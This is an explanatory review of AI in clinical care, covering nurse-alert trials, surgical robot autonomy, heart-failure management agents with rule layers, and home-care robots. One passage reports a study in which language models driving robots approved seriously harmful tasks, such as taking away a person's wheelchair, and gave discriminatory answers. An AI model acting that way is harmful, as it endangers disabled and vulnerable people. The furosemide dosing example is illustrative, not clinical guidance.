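Even accurate alarms may not help patients. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of these tools, includes a randomised trial at one American hospital, which was part of a study of 19,116 patients between 2007 and 2011. The alerts were good at identifying patients who would die or need intensive care, but sending the alerts to the nurse manager in real time changed neither outcome. The trial tested the alerts together with the response to them, so the problem may have been the response.

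### A trial that used nurses' own worry

Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on them more often and to write comments beside the vital signs, but other staff rarely read those comments. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* explains that the CONCERN early-warning system looks for such patterns in the record and shows them to the whole team. The system can detect a nurse's concern before the vital signs become abnormal.

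*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* is the protocol for a randomised trial that was to test the system for a year at two sites. The trial randomly assigned whole hospital units, rather than individual patients, to have the system or not. This design, called cluster randomisation, suits an alert that an entire team sees. The outcomes included deaths in hospital, length of stay, cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care.

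The team published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. The risk of dying in hospital was about a third lower on the units with CONCERN, and unplanned transfers to intensive care were more common. The extra transfers could mean that staff acted sooner. In slides from April 2026, Sarah Rossetti, who helped to develop the system, links the outcomes to earlier escalation (Rossetti). She is also a named inventor on a patent application for it, so a trial by an unconnected team would be valuable.

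This is much better evidence than any benchmark score, but CONCERN only warns human staff and does not place orders or treat patients. It also depends on nurses to observe patients and chart what they see. If a hospital introduced an agent that took over the charting, the extra comments of a worried nurse might disappear from the record. CONCERN would then lose its signal, and the hospital might not notice that the proven tool had become worse.

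### A company's claim of zero severe harm

Hippocratic AI, an American company whose voice agents talk with patients, reports a severe-harm rate of zero. In *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*, the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the AI industry, disputes the company's claim to outperform nurses.

A hospital would need to know four things to judge a figure of zero: how many conversations it covers, whether the people on the line were patients or testers, who decided what counted as severe, and whether anyone checked on the patients afterwards. A patient wrongly reassured on Monday might not become ill until Thursday, so a reviewer reading only Monday's transcript could miss the harm.

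The company's figure of zero also doesn't show that its system is safer than those in the NOHARM study, because an appointment reminder call offers fewer chances to cause severe harm than a specialist's question does. MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench didn't include the company's system, so their results neither support nor contradict its claim.

### What nurses and hospitals report

Benchmarks also can't show what happens when a hospital brings in many such tools at once. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, describes a night shift in which a nurse deals with at least eight kinds of AI. The nurse, Susan, is a fictional composite based on what real nurses told the researchers. She corrects AI-written summaries and orders, and leaves one patient's room because a remote "virtual nurse" tells her to check on another.

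According to El Financiero's *IA 'esclaviza' a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), the research behind the report consisted of eight focus groups with 16 nurses from six states, followed by a workshop with about 60. All belonged to National Nurses United, a union that has campaigned against hospitals' use of AI. Wells and Park acknowledge that they can't tell how common these experiences are. Focus groups like these can identify problems worth investigating, but not the rate of harm. Wells and Park also argue that the United States has enough nurses and that hospitals create shortages on their wards by cutting costs.

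Several complaints concern Timpani, scheduling software that the hospital company HCA uses in more than 130 hospitals. Nurses said it had scheduled them for six shifts in a row and had left one intensive care shift badly understaffed. A nurse in Missouri said that nobody at his hospital could change the schedule. HCA says that its nurse leaders can override the software and that staff get 98% of their shift preferences. It also says that the views of 16 union members are not a reasonable basis for judging the tool.

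The dispute continued in December, when nurses protested in Tampa against Palantir, which supplied the platform and engineers for Timpani. WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) reports that a union survey of 256 nurses who use the software found that it made understaffed shifts more likely. Palantir had earlier called the union's claims baseless and said that its software gets patients into beds sooner and prevents deaths. Neither side's figures come from an independent study.

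Scheduling software affects whether an agent's call for help reaches a nurse who has time to come. Remote monitoring raises a similar problem. A nurse in Nevada told the researchers that one remote worker, who watched patients in five facilities, had replaced his hospital's attendants, who sat with patients at risk of falling. He didn't know how many patients the worker was watching in total. A hospital could describe this arrangement as human supervision, even though the worker can't catch a patient who starts to fall.

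Surveys of nurses have produced conflicting results. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports on a Black Book Research poll of 202 nurses in August 2026. Nearly half were dissatisfied with how their hospitals had introduced AI, and 55% spent more time checking or correcting its output. Only 38% felt safe overriding it. A third had become less willing to report a near miss, which would hide events that hospitals need to know about.

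By contrast, 74% of the nurses in McKinsey's *Nurses share promise and pitfalls of AI* called AI "very helpful". But no more than 37% said they were very familiar with any one use of it, so some of the praise may have been for what AI could do rather than for tools they had used. A later survey of more than 500 American nurses, in McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, found that nearly 65% used more AI tools than a year earlier, though McKinsey concluded that the basics of care had barely changed.

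The hospital company HCA has said that Timpani saves nurse managers hundreds of hours. Michelle Collins, a nursing dean interviewed by IBJ, thinks it would be foolish to reject the technology, since people make mistakes as well. But she points out that it misses things nurses routinely notice, such as facial expressions and smells.

### How little agents do alone

Hospitals seldom let agents act without human involvement. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025, including developers, doctors, researchers and others who work with health AI. Almost all said that the systems in use needed continuing human oversight, and one called current systems "0% autonomous".

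One example was an assistant that helps doctors program implants for deep brain stimulation, a treatment that sends electrical pulses into the brain. It cut the doctor's time from 15 minutes per patient to five, and the doctor still reviewed the settings before they took effect. Most other successes were in documentation, billing and scheduling. The people interviewed attributed the limits to the law as much as to technology, because clinicians remain responsible for the outcome whatever the software advises.

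The researchers conclude that fully autonomous AI doesn't exist in clinical care. Their 20 interviews can't establish that, particularly as few interviewees were frontline clinicians and none were regulators. Insulin pumps already adjust doses overnight without a clinician, and Utah has since begun a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions. But the conclusion fits the other evidence on language-based agents on wards, including the review by Xu and colleagues, who found no agent with prospective evidence of an effect on care.

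Oversight also makes the benchmark scores harder to interpret. A hospital that plans to have a nurse approve every order needs to know how often the nurse and the agent together get orders wrong, which PhysicianBench doesn't measure. Before letting an agent work through the night, a hospital needs to know whether its performance holds up over many hours, as new results arrive and old ones go out of date. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite an analysis of published evaluations of AI agents, 83% of which measured technical correctness and only 5% of which looked at behaviour over time.

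## Surgical robots that act without a surgeon's hands

When an agent on a ward orders the wrong drug, a pharmacist or nurse may stop the order before the patient receives the drug. A surgical robot works directly on the body, so a wrong movement can do harm at once. Most surgical robots still follow a surgeon's hand movements, but research groups are trying to automate operations on soft organs. These are harder to automate than operations on bone, because soft tissue moves and changes shape when an instrument touches it.

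### How SRT-H works

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, July 2025) describes a system that performs part of a gallbladder removal with a da Vinci robot, which surgeons normally control by hand. The group, led from Johns Hopkins University, built the system from two neural networks, which it calls policies because each one turns camera images into a next action. The high-level policy chooses the next step and issues an instruction in English, which the low-level policy turns into movements of the instruments.

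*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains the cycle. Every three seconds, the high-level policy processes the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera that shows the inside of the body, and produces an instruction for the next step, such as "place second clip on left tube". If something has gone wrong, it also produces a correction, such as "move right arm to the right". It sets a flag that determines which one goes to the low-level policy. The low-level policy combines that instruction or correction with images from the endoscope and from cameras on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of motion. If the clip applier has overshot the tube, the flag should select the correction, and the robot moves back before trying again.

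Both policies learned by imitating people. The training data, described in *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), consist of more than 18,000 recordings from 34 pig gallbladders, about 20 hours in all. Two research assistants without a clinical background made the recordings after a surgical resident trained them. In some recordings, they deliberately started from a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and showed how to recover.

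Very few of the recordings contain a real cut. The assistants disabled the latches on the clips and stopped the scissors before they closed so that they could reuse each organ, and made the real cut only in the last repetition. Each of the 34 organs had two tubes, so the recordings contain at most 68 real cuts. SRT-H therefore had thousands of examples of how to position an instrument but few of what tissue looks like after a cut.

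### The test on eight organs

The gallbladder empties through the cystic duct and gets its blood from the cystic artery. To remove it, a surgeon exposes both, clips them shut, cuts them, and then separates the gallbladder from the liver. SRT-H did only the clipping and cutting, on eight pig organs outside the body that it had not been trained on.

The researchers divided this phase into 17 steps. Nine are actions on the organ: grasping the gallbladder, placing three clips on each tube and cutting each tube once. In the other eight, the robot returns to its starting position, where a person can load a new clip or change the tool. SRT-H completed all 17 steps on all eight organs with no other help, but eight successes are too few to show that failures would be rare. The paper's term for this, "step-level autonomy", is more accurate than "really a full procedure", as Axel Krieger, one of the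 paper's authors, calls it in ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*.

According to ZME Science, the robot corrected itself about six times per organ, a high number for a task with only nine steps that act on the organ. Videos on the project page for *SRT-H* show the gripper missing the gallbladder and the clip applier overshooting its target. In another video, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once and, after a correction, clips only one.

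*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level policy identified the right next step 97% of the time, correctly determined whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, and chose the right correction 70% of the time. At 97% accuracy, about three of the 100 instructions given in five minutes would name the wrong step. Most of these errors may not matter, because a new instruction follows three seconds later. But a wrong instruction to close the scissors could do permanent damage within those three seconds.

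In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, SRT-H moved its instruments more smoothly and over shorter distances but took nearly 41% longer. The researchers had altered the robot's instruments to make the motions without clipping or cutting, so that the surgeon could work on the same organs. The comparison therefore can't show whose clips would have held better.

The test also left out much of what makes surgery dangerous. A detached organ doesn't bleed or move with breathing, and there is no patient to develop complications later. The robot still performed well when the researchers used red dye to simulate blood, but dye doesn't keep welling up from a torn vessel and hiding it. The cameras on the instruments are also too bulky for the small openings used in keyhole surgery.

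Hansen and colleagues report that, before the training recordings began, people dissected the tissue until both tubes were clearly visible and clamped the duct so that bile wouldn't leak. The team also excluded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. If the team chose the eight test organs in the same way, the robot never encountered the cases in which a surgeon is most likely to cut the wrong tube.

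### Robots that have operated on living animals

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), an earlier robot from Krieger's group, sews soft tissue. TagTeam's *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot* reports that it successfully operated on a live pig in 2022. STAR plans its stitches from three-dimensional images and fluorescent markers on the tissue, and follows a sequence of states that engineers wrote by hand. SRT-H needs no markers and learns from examples, so it should be easier to use in an ordinary operating theatre. But because the two robots work so differently, STAR's success in a live pig is little evidence of how SRT-H would perform in an animal that breathes and bleeds.

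A learned policy has since operated on living animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (September 2026), a surgeon operated on live rabbits using instruments that recorded the movements. The researchers trained a policy on such recordings and had it try to remove the appendix from four live rabbits in one day, with an instrument that cuts and seals tissue by electric current. It succeeded in three. The policy controlled the robot for only 15 to 34 seconds in each of these rabbits, including three to five seconds with the current on, so people presumably did most of the operation. In the fourth rabbit, one of the robot's arms was in an awkward position when the policy was due to take control, and a safety program stopped the arm before the policy could move it.

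### Humanoid robots under a surgeon's control

*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2026) reports two gallbladder removals from live pigs at the University of California San Diego. A senior surgeon wearing a headset moved two hand controllers, and software converted those movements into movements of a Unitree G1, a general-purpose humanoid robot that anyone can buy. The robot held instruments designed for human hands. It made no decisions, although it looks more independent than a da Vinci.

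| | First operation | Second operation |
|---|---|---|
| Start to first dissection (min:s) | 4:31 | 2:12 |
| Dissection until duct and artery were clearly visible | 15:42 | 6:19 |
| Clipping, which people did by hand | 4:04 | 3:19 |
| Freeing the gallbladder from the liver | 31:58 | 23:08 |
| Total active time at the controls | 56:15 | 31:59 |
| Times the team positioned or recalibrated the robot | 8 | 4 |
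| Pauses longer than three minutes | 2 | 3 |

The totals leave out the pauses. The paper's total for the second operation also doesn't match its four stages, which add up to nearly 35 minutes. Even so, the timings show that SRT-H has automated only a small part of the operation. Clipping took about four minutes, and exposing the tubes and freeing the gallbladder took most of the rest.

The first operation had no major complications. In the second, a little bile spilled and the liver bled where the gallbladder had been attached, and the team controlled this with suction and an electrical instrument. The team did not have to switch to conventional surgery in either operation. The second was faster, but with two animals and one surgeon at the controls, nobody can tell how much of the time saved came from practice.

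The humanoid robot followed the surgeon's hands with a delay of about 156 milliseconds. Liang and colleagues cite earlier studies that recommend less than 150 for surgical robots. In bench tests, the instrument strayed about 1.3 mm when tracing a straight line but about 10 mm when tracing a circle 80 mm across. Clinical robots are accurate to about 1 mm. Thirteen surgeons also moved pegs across a board, a standard training exercise. The average time was 118 seconds with a da Vinci Xi, 560 with the humanoid and 878 with hand-held instruments.

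These results don't fit a claim in UC San Diego's announcement, *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, where Shanglei Liu, one of the paper's senior authors, calls a procedure with the humanoid "just as precise" as one with a specialised surgical robot. The announcement also says that two robots working side by side performed one of the operations. But according to the paper, the second robot held the camera and tissue only briefly, and a human assistant did most of that work.

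### What robots already do in patients

Robots have performed surgical steps on patients by themselves for years, but they follow a plan that a person has approved. Lee and colleagues reviewed the 49 surgical robots cleared in the United States and placed none above level 3. One of the 49 mills bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. A level 2 robot removes prostate tissue with a jet of water after the doctor has completed a treatment map. Lee and colleagues found that only 19 of the 49 robots, including all three at level 3, had accompanying data from clinical testing.

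Newer reviews describe the same pattern. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, from July 2026, describes dental robots that can drill the jaw or place an implant under a clinician's continuous supervision, and puts them at level 2. *Surgery 4.0* adds radiosurgery, in which a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain. Bone and skull keep their shape, so a plan made beforehand still fits when the machine starts, whereas a gallbladder shifts as soon as an instrument pulls on it.

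There seems to be no report of a learned policy like SRT-H's operating on a living person. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, found no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in chest surgery. John McGrath, who chairs NHS England's robotics steering committee, called the SRT-H results "impressive" but said clinical use was still years away, according to ZME Science.

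ZME Science puts SRT-H at level 4, which looks too high, as it does for bone-milling robots. The researchers fixed the order of the 17 steps in advance and trained the policies on organs in which people had already exposed the right tubes. The robot therefore made few of the medical decisions that level 4 requires.

### Taking over during an operation

Developers expect a surgeon to watch robots like SRT-H and take over if something goes wrong. To do this, the surgeon has to notice the problem, understand it and act, sometimes within a second or two. ZME Science reports that people can override SRT-H by voice or touchscreen, but if the scissors are closing on the wrong tube, they may have closed by the time the surgeon has said "stop" and the robot has responded. A surgeon can usually remove a misplaced clip, but a cut is permanent. If it goes through the main bile duct, which carries bile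 from the liver to the gut, the patient may need major surgery to repair it.

A surgeon who has only watched the screen may also have to work out where the artery lies and how firmly the tissue is attached while the artery is bleeding, whereas one who has done the dissection remembers. To take over, the surgeon also needs to have their hands on the controls, and the controls have to match the current position of the instruments. The fourth rabbit shows how an arm's position can spoil a handover, although in that case control was passing to the machine. A surgeon taking over in an emergency can't start again with the arm in a better place.

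A delay in the controls makes this worse. An instrument moving at 20 mm a second travels about 3 mm during the 156-millisecond delay that Liang and colleagues measured, and about another 20 mm in the second or so that a surgeon might need to react.

The simplest fallback is for the robot to stop and hold still. This works between steps, and the San Diego team held the instruments steady whenever it paused to recalibrate. But holding still does not stop a vessel from bleeding, and if the instrument is gripping tissue, each breath may pull the tissue against it.

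Some designs try to involve the surgeon before anything goes wrong. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review, describes STAR as shifting control between surgeon and software according to the software's level of confidence. SRT-H's developers are considering adding uncertainty estimates too. Such estimates help when confidence is low, but not when the software mistakes one of the two tubes for the other with high confidence.

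A robot could also wait for the surgeon's approval before every cut. SRT-H makes two cuts per organ, so this would take little time, and the surgeon could study a still picture instead of having to react to a moving instrument. Approval would work less well for the dissection, where the robot would make many small movements, any of which could tear a vessel.

### The case for autonomy and surgeons' objections

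The developers' main argument is that these robots could widen access to surgery. Hansen and colleagues cite a forecast that the United States will be short of about 20,000 general surgeons by 2030. Michael Yip, a senior author of the San Diego study and co-founder of a robotics company, argues in the university's announcement that remotely operated and autonomous humanoids could bring critical surgery to patients who would otherwise go without. The robots in the study weigh 60 pounds, compared with about 1,800 for a specialised system, and cost much less. They were slow, but Liu points out that the first robotic keyhole operation took six hours and such an operation now takes 30 minutes.

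Remote control would let a surgeon in a city operate in a distant hospital, but it would take as much of the surgeon's time as before. Autonomy would free that time only if one surgeon could supervise several operations at once or leave the room, and either would make it slower for the surgeon to take over. A remote hospital would also still need an anaesthetist, someone to load clips, and someone who could finish the operation by hand if the robot failed. The San Diego team had surgeons at the table who could switch to conventional surgery, and it had set rules for when to do so, for instance if the animal became unstable.

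Surgeons' objections to these robots are mostly about readiness. Nuha Yassin, who leads on robotic surgery at the Royal College of Surgeons of England, called for careful exploration of how the SRT-H findings could safely lead to a human pilot. In San Diego, four surgeons and trainees who had set up, assisted or controlled the humanoid rated its readiness for clinical use at 2.5 out of 5. They reported that it sometimes overheated, and that its limited strength and reach required more vigilance from the surgeon and frequent repositioning. The team put gloves over the robot's arms, which wouldn't keep it sterile enough for human surgery, and commercial humanoids have no parts that a hospital can sterilise with steam.

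Automating the surgical assistant's work may be a safer place to start. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* calls camera control a natural entry point for autonomy, because it relieves a routine burden without replacing the surgeon's judgement. In *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*, Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026) had a Unitree G1 hold the endoscope while a surgeon operated on the sinuses of a cadaver. The robot managed the physical work, but a person controlled it throughout, so it didn't reduce the number of staff.

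## Care at home by software agents and robots

A home lacks most of the safeguards that help hospital staff correct a mistake. On the wards that Khanna and colleagues studied, an unanswered alert went to another nurse on the same floor. At home, it may go to a daughter asleep in another town. Measurements are also less reliable, because a patient may put the blood pressure cuff on over a sleeve or step on the scales in shoes. The surroundings are uncontrolled and may include loose rugs, a dog and steep stairs. A ward nurse can reach the bed in a minute, while an ambulance in the countryside may take half an hour or more.

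Software agents could adjust treatment between visits, and robots could help with lifting, feeding and washing. The largest American effort so far concerns software for heart failure.

### The ADVOCATE programme

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly or fills too poorly to meet the body's needs, and fluid collects in the legs and lungs. Clinicians treat it with four classes of drug, starting them and raising the doses over months while checking blood pressure, kidney function and other blood results. Atman Health (2026), one of the companies in the programme, says that in major patient registries only about 1% of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three of the four classes. It also cites an analysis in which 1,454 of the 3,143 US counties had no practising cardiologist.

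ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) describes an agent that a clinician would prescribe to a patient, who would talk to it through an app or by phone at any hour. The agent would read the patient's records and data from home devices, answer questions, change appointments, start and adjust prescriptions, and call in the clinical team when necessary. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, says in Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* that the agent should manage what a cardiologist could do over the phone. He chose a narrow use partly because the "FDA cannot authorize an AI doctor" but can authorise a technology that improves outcomes in heart failure.

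The original plan also covered patients who had had a heart attack. Apadula, in *ARPA-H’s ADVOCATE Program*, reports that an amendment dropped these patients and made a high degree of automation a primary consideration in choosing the teams. An agent that does more without a clinician can reach more patients, but it also leaves fewer chances for anyone to catch its mistakes.

ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million in the first year of a four-year, $62.7 million programme. The January plan divides the work into three stages over 39 months in total.

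| Months | Work | Test | What ARPA-H looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | Build prototypes | Synthetic patients, from month 9 | More than 85% of actions appropriate, serious errors below 5% |
| 13–24 | Connect the agent to health records and prepare it for the FDA | Comparison with cardiologists on real or simulated patients, from month 21 | More than 95% of actions appropriate, serious errors below 3% |
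| 25–39 | Use the agent in health systems | Randomised comparison with usual care | Hospital admissions, emergency visits, deaths from heart disease, serious adverse events |

ARPA-H can drop teams after each of the first two stages, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate them independently.

The table of targets gives the 3% without a denominator. If the target is 3% of treatment decisions, and the agent makes one decision every two weeks, a patient would have about a 55% chance of at least one serious error in a year (1 − 0.97^26 ≈ 0.55, if the errors are independent). If it is 3% of patients over a year, the target is far stricter. The programme will need to define the denominator before anyone can judge whether an agent that meets the target is safe enough.

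The companies must also submit their agents to the FDA within 24 months of the contract award, around September 2028. On this schedule, they would apply before the large randomised studies had produced results. They would have to rely on the comparisons with cardiologists and on smaller studies, such as Atman's planned single-centre study in shadow mode, and the FDA could ask for more evidence.

The ADVOCATE programme has no results yet. In early December 2026 its ARPA-H web page, *ADVOCATE*, set out the aims but reported no tests and no patients treated. Duke University will lead trials in five health systems with large rural populations, and Kaiser Permanente will run others across 21 medical centres. In Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI*, Manesh Patel, the Duke group's technical lead, says AI is reshaping medicine "with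 great promise but little proof".

### Who decides, the model or the rules

Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc are building agents for ADVOCATE, and Stanford University is building supervisory software to check the agents. The companies' designs differ most in how much they leave to a language model.

Atman Health uses a language model to interpret records and talk to patients, while a separate, deterministic program makes the clinical decisions, so the same facts always produce the same decision. The program contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria and 6,900 schedules for adjusting doses. It checks for reasons not to give a drug before proposing one, and records the logic and evidence behind each recommendation. Rahul Deo, a co-founder, argues that a doctor must be able to ask what the system checked and whether it gets the same answer every time.

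UpDoc also separates conversation from clinical authority, but its rules, as ARPA-H describes them, check each proposed action before it takes effect. Such a check can block a harmful action but can't add a necessary one that the AI failed to propose. This limit is serious because more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI advice were omissions. A program like Atman's could avoid some omissions if it applied its rules to every patient each day, whether or not the language model had noticed a problem.

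Tempus, which will receive up to $9.5 million, plans to continuously track health records and readings from home heart rate monitors. The system would analyse a patient's data more deeply when it detected a meaningful change. The company's announcement doesn't mention a separate rule system, although a press release may leave out such details.

A simpler product from UpDoc already uses a rule layer for one drug. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and how to adjust the dose. One part of the software talks to the patient, and another calculates the dose from the clinician's settings. The FDA cleared the product in December 2025 as a drug-dose calculator. The agency's review relied on software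 documentation and tests of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely, and it included no clinical studies.

*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of an earlier system, in which 32 adults with type 2 diabetes were randomly assigned to a voice application or standard care. The median time to the best insulin dose was 15 days with the application and more than 56 days without it. This large difference suggests that frequent contact can speed up treatment at home. But 32 people are too few to reveal a rare harm, and the trial ended in 2022, before UpDoc announced that it was using large language models.

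### One change to a diuretic

The following example shows how a rule layer might handle a decision in heart failure. The numbers are illustrative, and the example is not a treatment protocol.

A man of 74 lives alone and takes 40 mg of furosemide every morning. The drug is a diuretic, which makes the kidneys pass more water. He weighs 80.0 kg on Monday and 82.1 kg on Thursday, so he is probably retaining fluid. The agent phones him. He says his ankles are swollen, but he isn't dizzy and can breathe comfortably lying down. The language model turns his answers into structured data and proposes 80 mg a day for three days. The rule system then checks the proposal.

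| Rule | The patient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight gain of at least 2 kg in three days | 2.1 kg | Pass |
| Upper blood pressure reading of at least 100, taken today | 118 | Pass |
| Potassium between 3.8 and 5.3, tested within 14 days | 4.2, nine days ago | Pass |
| Kidney filtration rate of at least 30, tested within 14 days | 48, nine days ago | Pass |
| Dose no higher than 80 mg a day | 80 mg | Pass |
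| No breathlessness at rest or lying flat | None reported | Pass |

The agent tells the patient to take two furosemide tablets each morning from Friday to Sunday and to go back to one on Monday. It also books a blood test and phones him every day. If his potassium had been 3.4 mmol/L, the rules would have blocked the change, because furosemide lowers potassium, and the agent would have passed the case to a nurse. It should also pass the case to a nurse if the last blood test is 40 days old, because that result can't show that his potassium is normal now.

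The rules depend on the facts the language model gives them. Shrestha (2026), in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, argues that when fixed rules set the dose, the main danger is that the model extracts or passes on the wrong facts, such as a wrong unit or a missed symptom. Shrestha's firm sells help with FDA applications, but the argument is sound. Suppose the man mentions that he has slept in his armchair for two nights. People with heart failure often do this because they have trouble breathing when they lie flat. If the model records only that he slept well, his answers pass every rule, and a man who needs to see a doctor that day gets extra tablets instead. The agent could reduce this risk by asking him directly about lying flat and reading his answers back to him.

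Some facts never reach the system. The man may be taking ibuprofen bought without a prescription, which can cause fluid retention and, together with a diuretic, damage the kidneys. His heavier brother may also have used the scales, and the brother's weight been recorded as his.

Designers could write stricter rules that send more cases to a clinician, but the reason for building the agent is a shortage of staff to handle such cases. If an agent looked after 2,000 patients and escalated 2% of them each day, the clinic would need enough staff to answer 40 cases promptly every day, including at weekends.

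### Robots for physical care

An agent can double the man's diuretic by phone, but he will then need the toilet more often, and the agent can't help him get there. If he gets up more at night, he is also more likely to fall. Most robots that could help him are still at the demonstration stage.

In 2025, engineers at MIT presented E-BAR, a robot with two arms that work as moving handlebars. It follows behind a person, supports their weight as they sit down or stand up, and can inflate airbags to catch them if they fall. An operator steered it by remote control. That year, Waseda University in Tokyo showed AIREC, a humanoid weighing about 150 kg, rolling a man onto his side, which carers do to change a nappy or prevent pressure sores. Neither demonstration was a clinical trial, so we can't tell from them how often the robots would hurt someone.

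Feeding is easier to automate than washing, because a device can do part of the task without touching the person, while a washing robot has to move over wet, bare and often fragile skin. Feeding arms already on sale bring a spoon from a bowl to a set position when the user presses a switch, and the user leans forward to take the food. They suit someone who can't lift a spoon but can swallow safely, but not someone who chokes easily, because a carer has to notice the choking and respond.

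Remote operators also do some of the work that buyers might credit to the robot. In late 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for housework. When NEO can't do a chore on its own, an employee can control it remotely through its cameras, with the owner's permission. One nurse could help people in several towns this way, but each task would still take up the nurse's time, as remote surgery takes up the surgeon's.

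### What ISO 13482 covers

ISO 13482, published in 2014, is the international safety standard for personal care robots. It covers robots that fetch and carry (mobile servants), support a person's movements (physical assistants) or transport a person (carriers). Manufacturers have to identify their robot's hazards and reduce the risks. The hazards include collisions, tipping over, harmful contact, navigation errors and wrong decisions by the robot. The standard also has requirements for control functions such as speed and force limits, stability, and a protective stop, which halts the robot when it detects danger. ISO has been revising the standard, and the draft extends it to service robots more generally.

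These requirements are difficult to apply in care. A robot can often protect a bystander by keeping its contact forces low, but one that lifts a 60 kg woman must push upwards with about 590 newtons in total. Its safety depends on how it spreads that force over her body and whether it detects that she is in pain. A protective stop can also be dangerous, because stopping halfway through a lift leaves her suspended until someone arrives. The robot therefore needs a way to lower her gently, even after a power cut.

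ISO 13482 also excludes robots that are medical devices. A robot that helped the man out of bed and adjusted his diuretic would raise questions under both that standard and the rules for medical devices. Neither alone would cover a case in which the drug made him dizzy while the robot was helping him up.

### Robots that follow spoken instructions

Developers increasingly use language models to turn spoken requests into a robot's actions. Hundt and colleagues tested several models for this role in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025). Their written questions covered how a robot should treat different people and whether it should carry out various tasks, some of them harmful or illegal. Every model approved at least one seriously harmful task. Models accepted, for example, instructions to take away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Some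 also gave discriminatory answers when a question mentioned a person's religion, nationality or disability.

The tests used written prompts rather than working robots, and the models are now old, so they don't measure how often a current robot would do such things. But they show that a developer can't assume a model will refuse an order just because it is obviously harmful to a person.

A rule layer might help here too, but physical actions are harder to put into rules than drug doses. A rule against taking away a walking frame would also stop a robot from moving the frame out of its owner's path. The harm depends on whether the owner can still reach the frame, which the robot has to judge from its cameras.

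### Privacy, consent and family carers

An agent that looks after someone all day collects far more information about them than a clinic does, including when they sleep, whom they talk to and how often they use the toilet. A robot that helps with washing needs to sense a naked body. ARPA-H requires encryption, access controls and records of who used the data. It also expects the teams to share project data with one another, and possibly with federal agencies, after removing identifying details. Sharing data may make the agents safer, because teams can learn from one another's failures. But a recorded conversation can identify a patient even without a name, and it may include a visitor who never agreed to take part.

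Consent is harder when the patient has dementia. A woman may understand and accept the system at first, then three months later be frightened by its voice in her kitchen. If she can no longer decide for herself, a relative or other legal representative may consent for her, depending on local law, but that consent shouldn't settle every later encounter. If she pushes the robot away while it is trying to wash her, it should stop, and a person should find out why she did. Stopping can also harm her if she hasn't taken her tablets or is lying in a wet bed. Human carers face the same conflict, but they can make tea, wait ten minutes and try again.

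Dementia also makes the agent's information less reliable. The man in the diuretic example had to report his symptoms and remember to take two tablets until Sunday. If he forgot that he had taken them and took two more, the rule layer would not detect the extra dose. A daughter could do this for him, but then she would have to weigh him, charge the devices and answer calls at night. A trial that counted only clinicians' time would miss this work. But a reliable system might let her sleep through most nights.

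### When the power or connection fails

If a software agent that only gives instructions fails, the patient can continue with the last plan a clinician approved. Temporary changes are an exception. If the agent tells a patient to take two tablets "for now" and the connection then fails, he might continue for weeks and become dehydrated. The agent therefore needs to give him the end date at the start, preferably in writing. The clinic also needs an alarm for when his data stop arriving, since the cause could be a broken router or a fall.

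Besides having fallback instructions, a robot should be able to finish or safely undo a movement using only its own battery and computer. The patient then needs a person who can come, because a patient who can't get out of bed may have only a few hours before thirst, pain or a full bladder becomes a serious problem.

### When the alternative is no carer

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, warned in a statement quoted by Fierce Healthcare that autonomous AI without clear physician oversight "raises serious concerns about patient safety". In support of the programme, Warraich argues that people already die because they can't reach a clinician who could guide their treatment. Both can be right, because the risk of using an agent depends on what care the patient would otherwise get. If a patient already sees a heart-failure nurse every two weeks, the agent has to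 be at least as good as the nurse, but a less accurate agent might still do more good than harm for someone who sees a cardiologist once a year.

ADVOCATE's randomised studies will compare the agent with usual care, which may or may not include regular specialist care. The results would be more useful if the health systems reported them separately for patients with and without it, because an average could hide a benefit to people who have little care and a harm to people who have good care.

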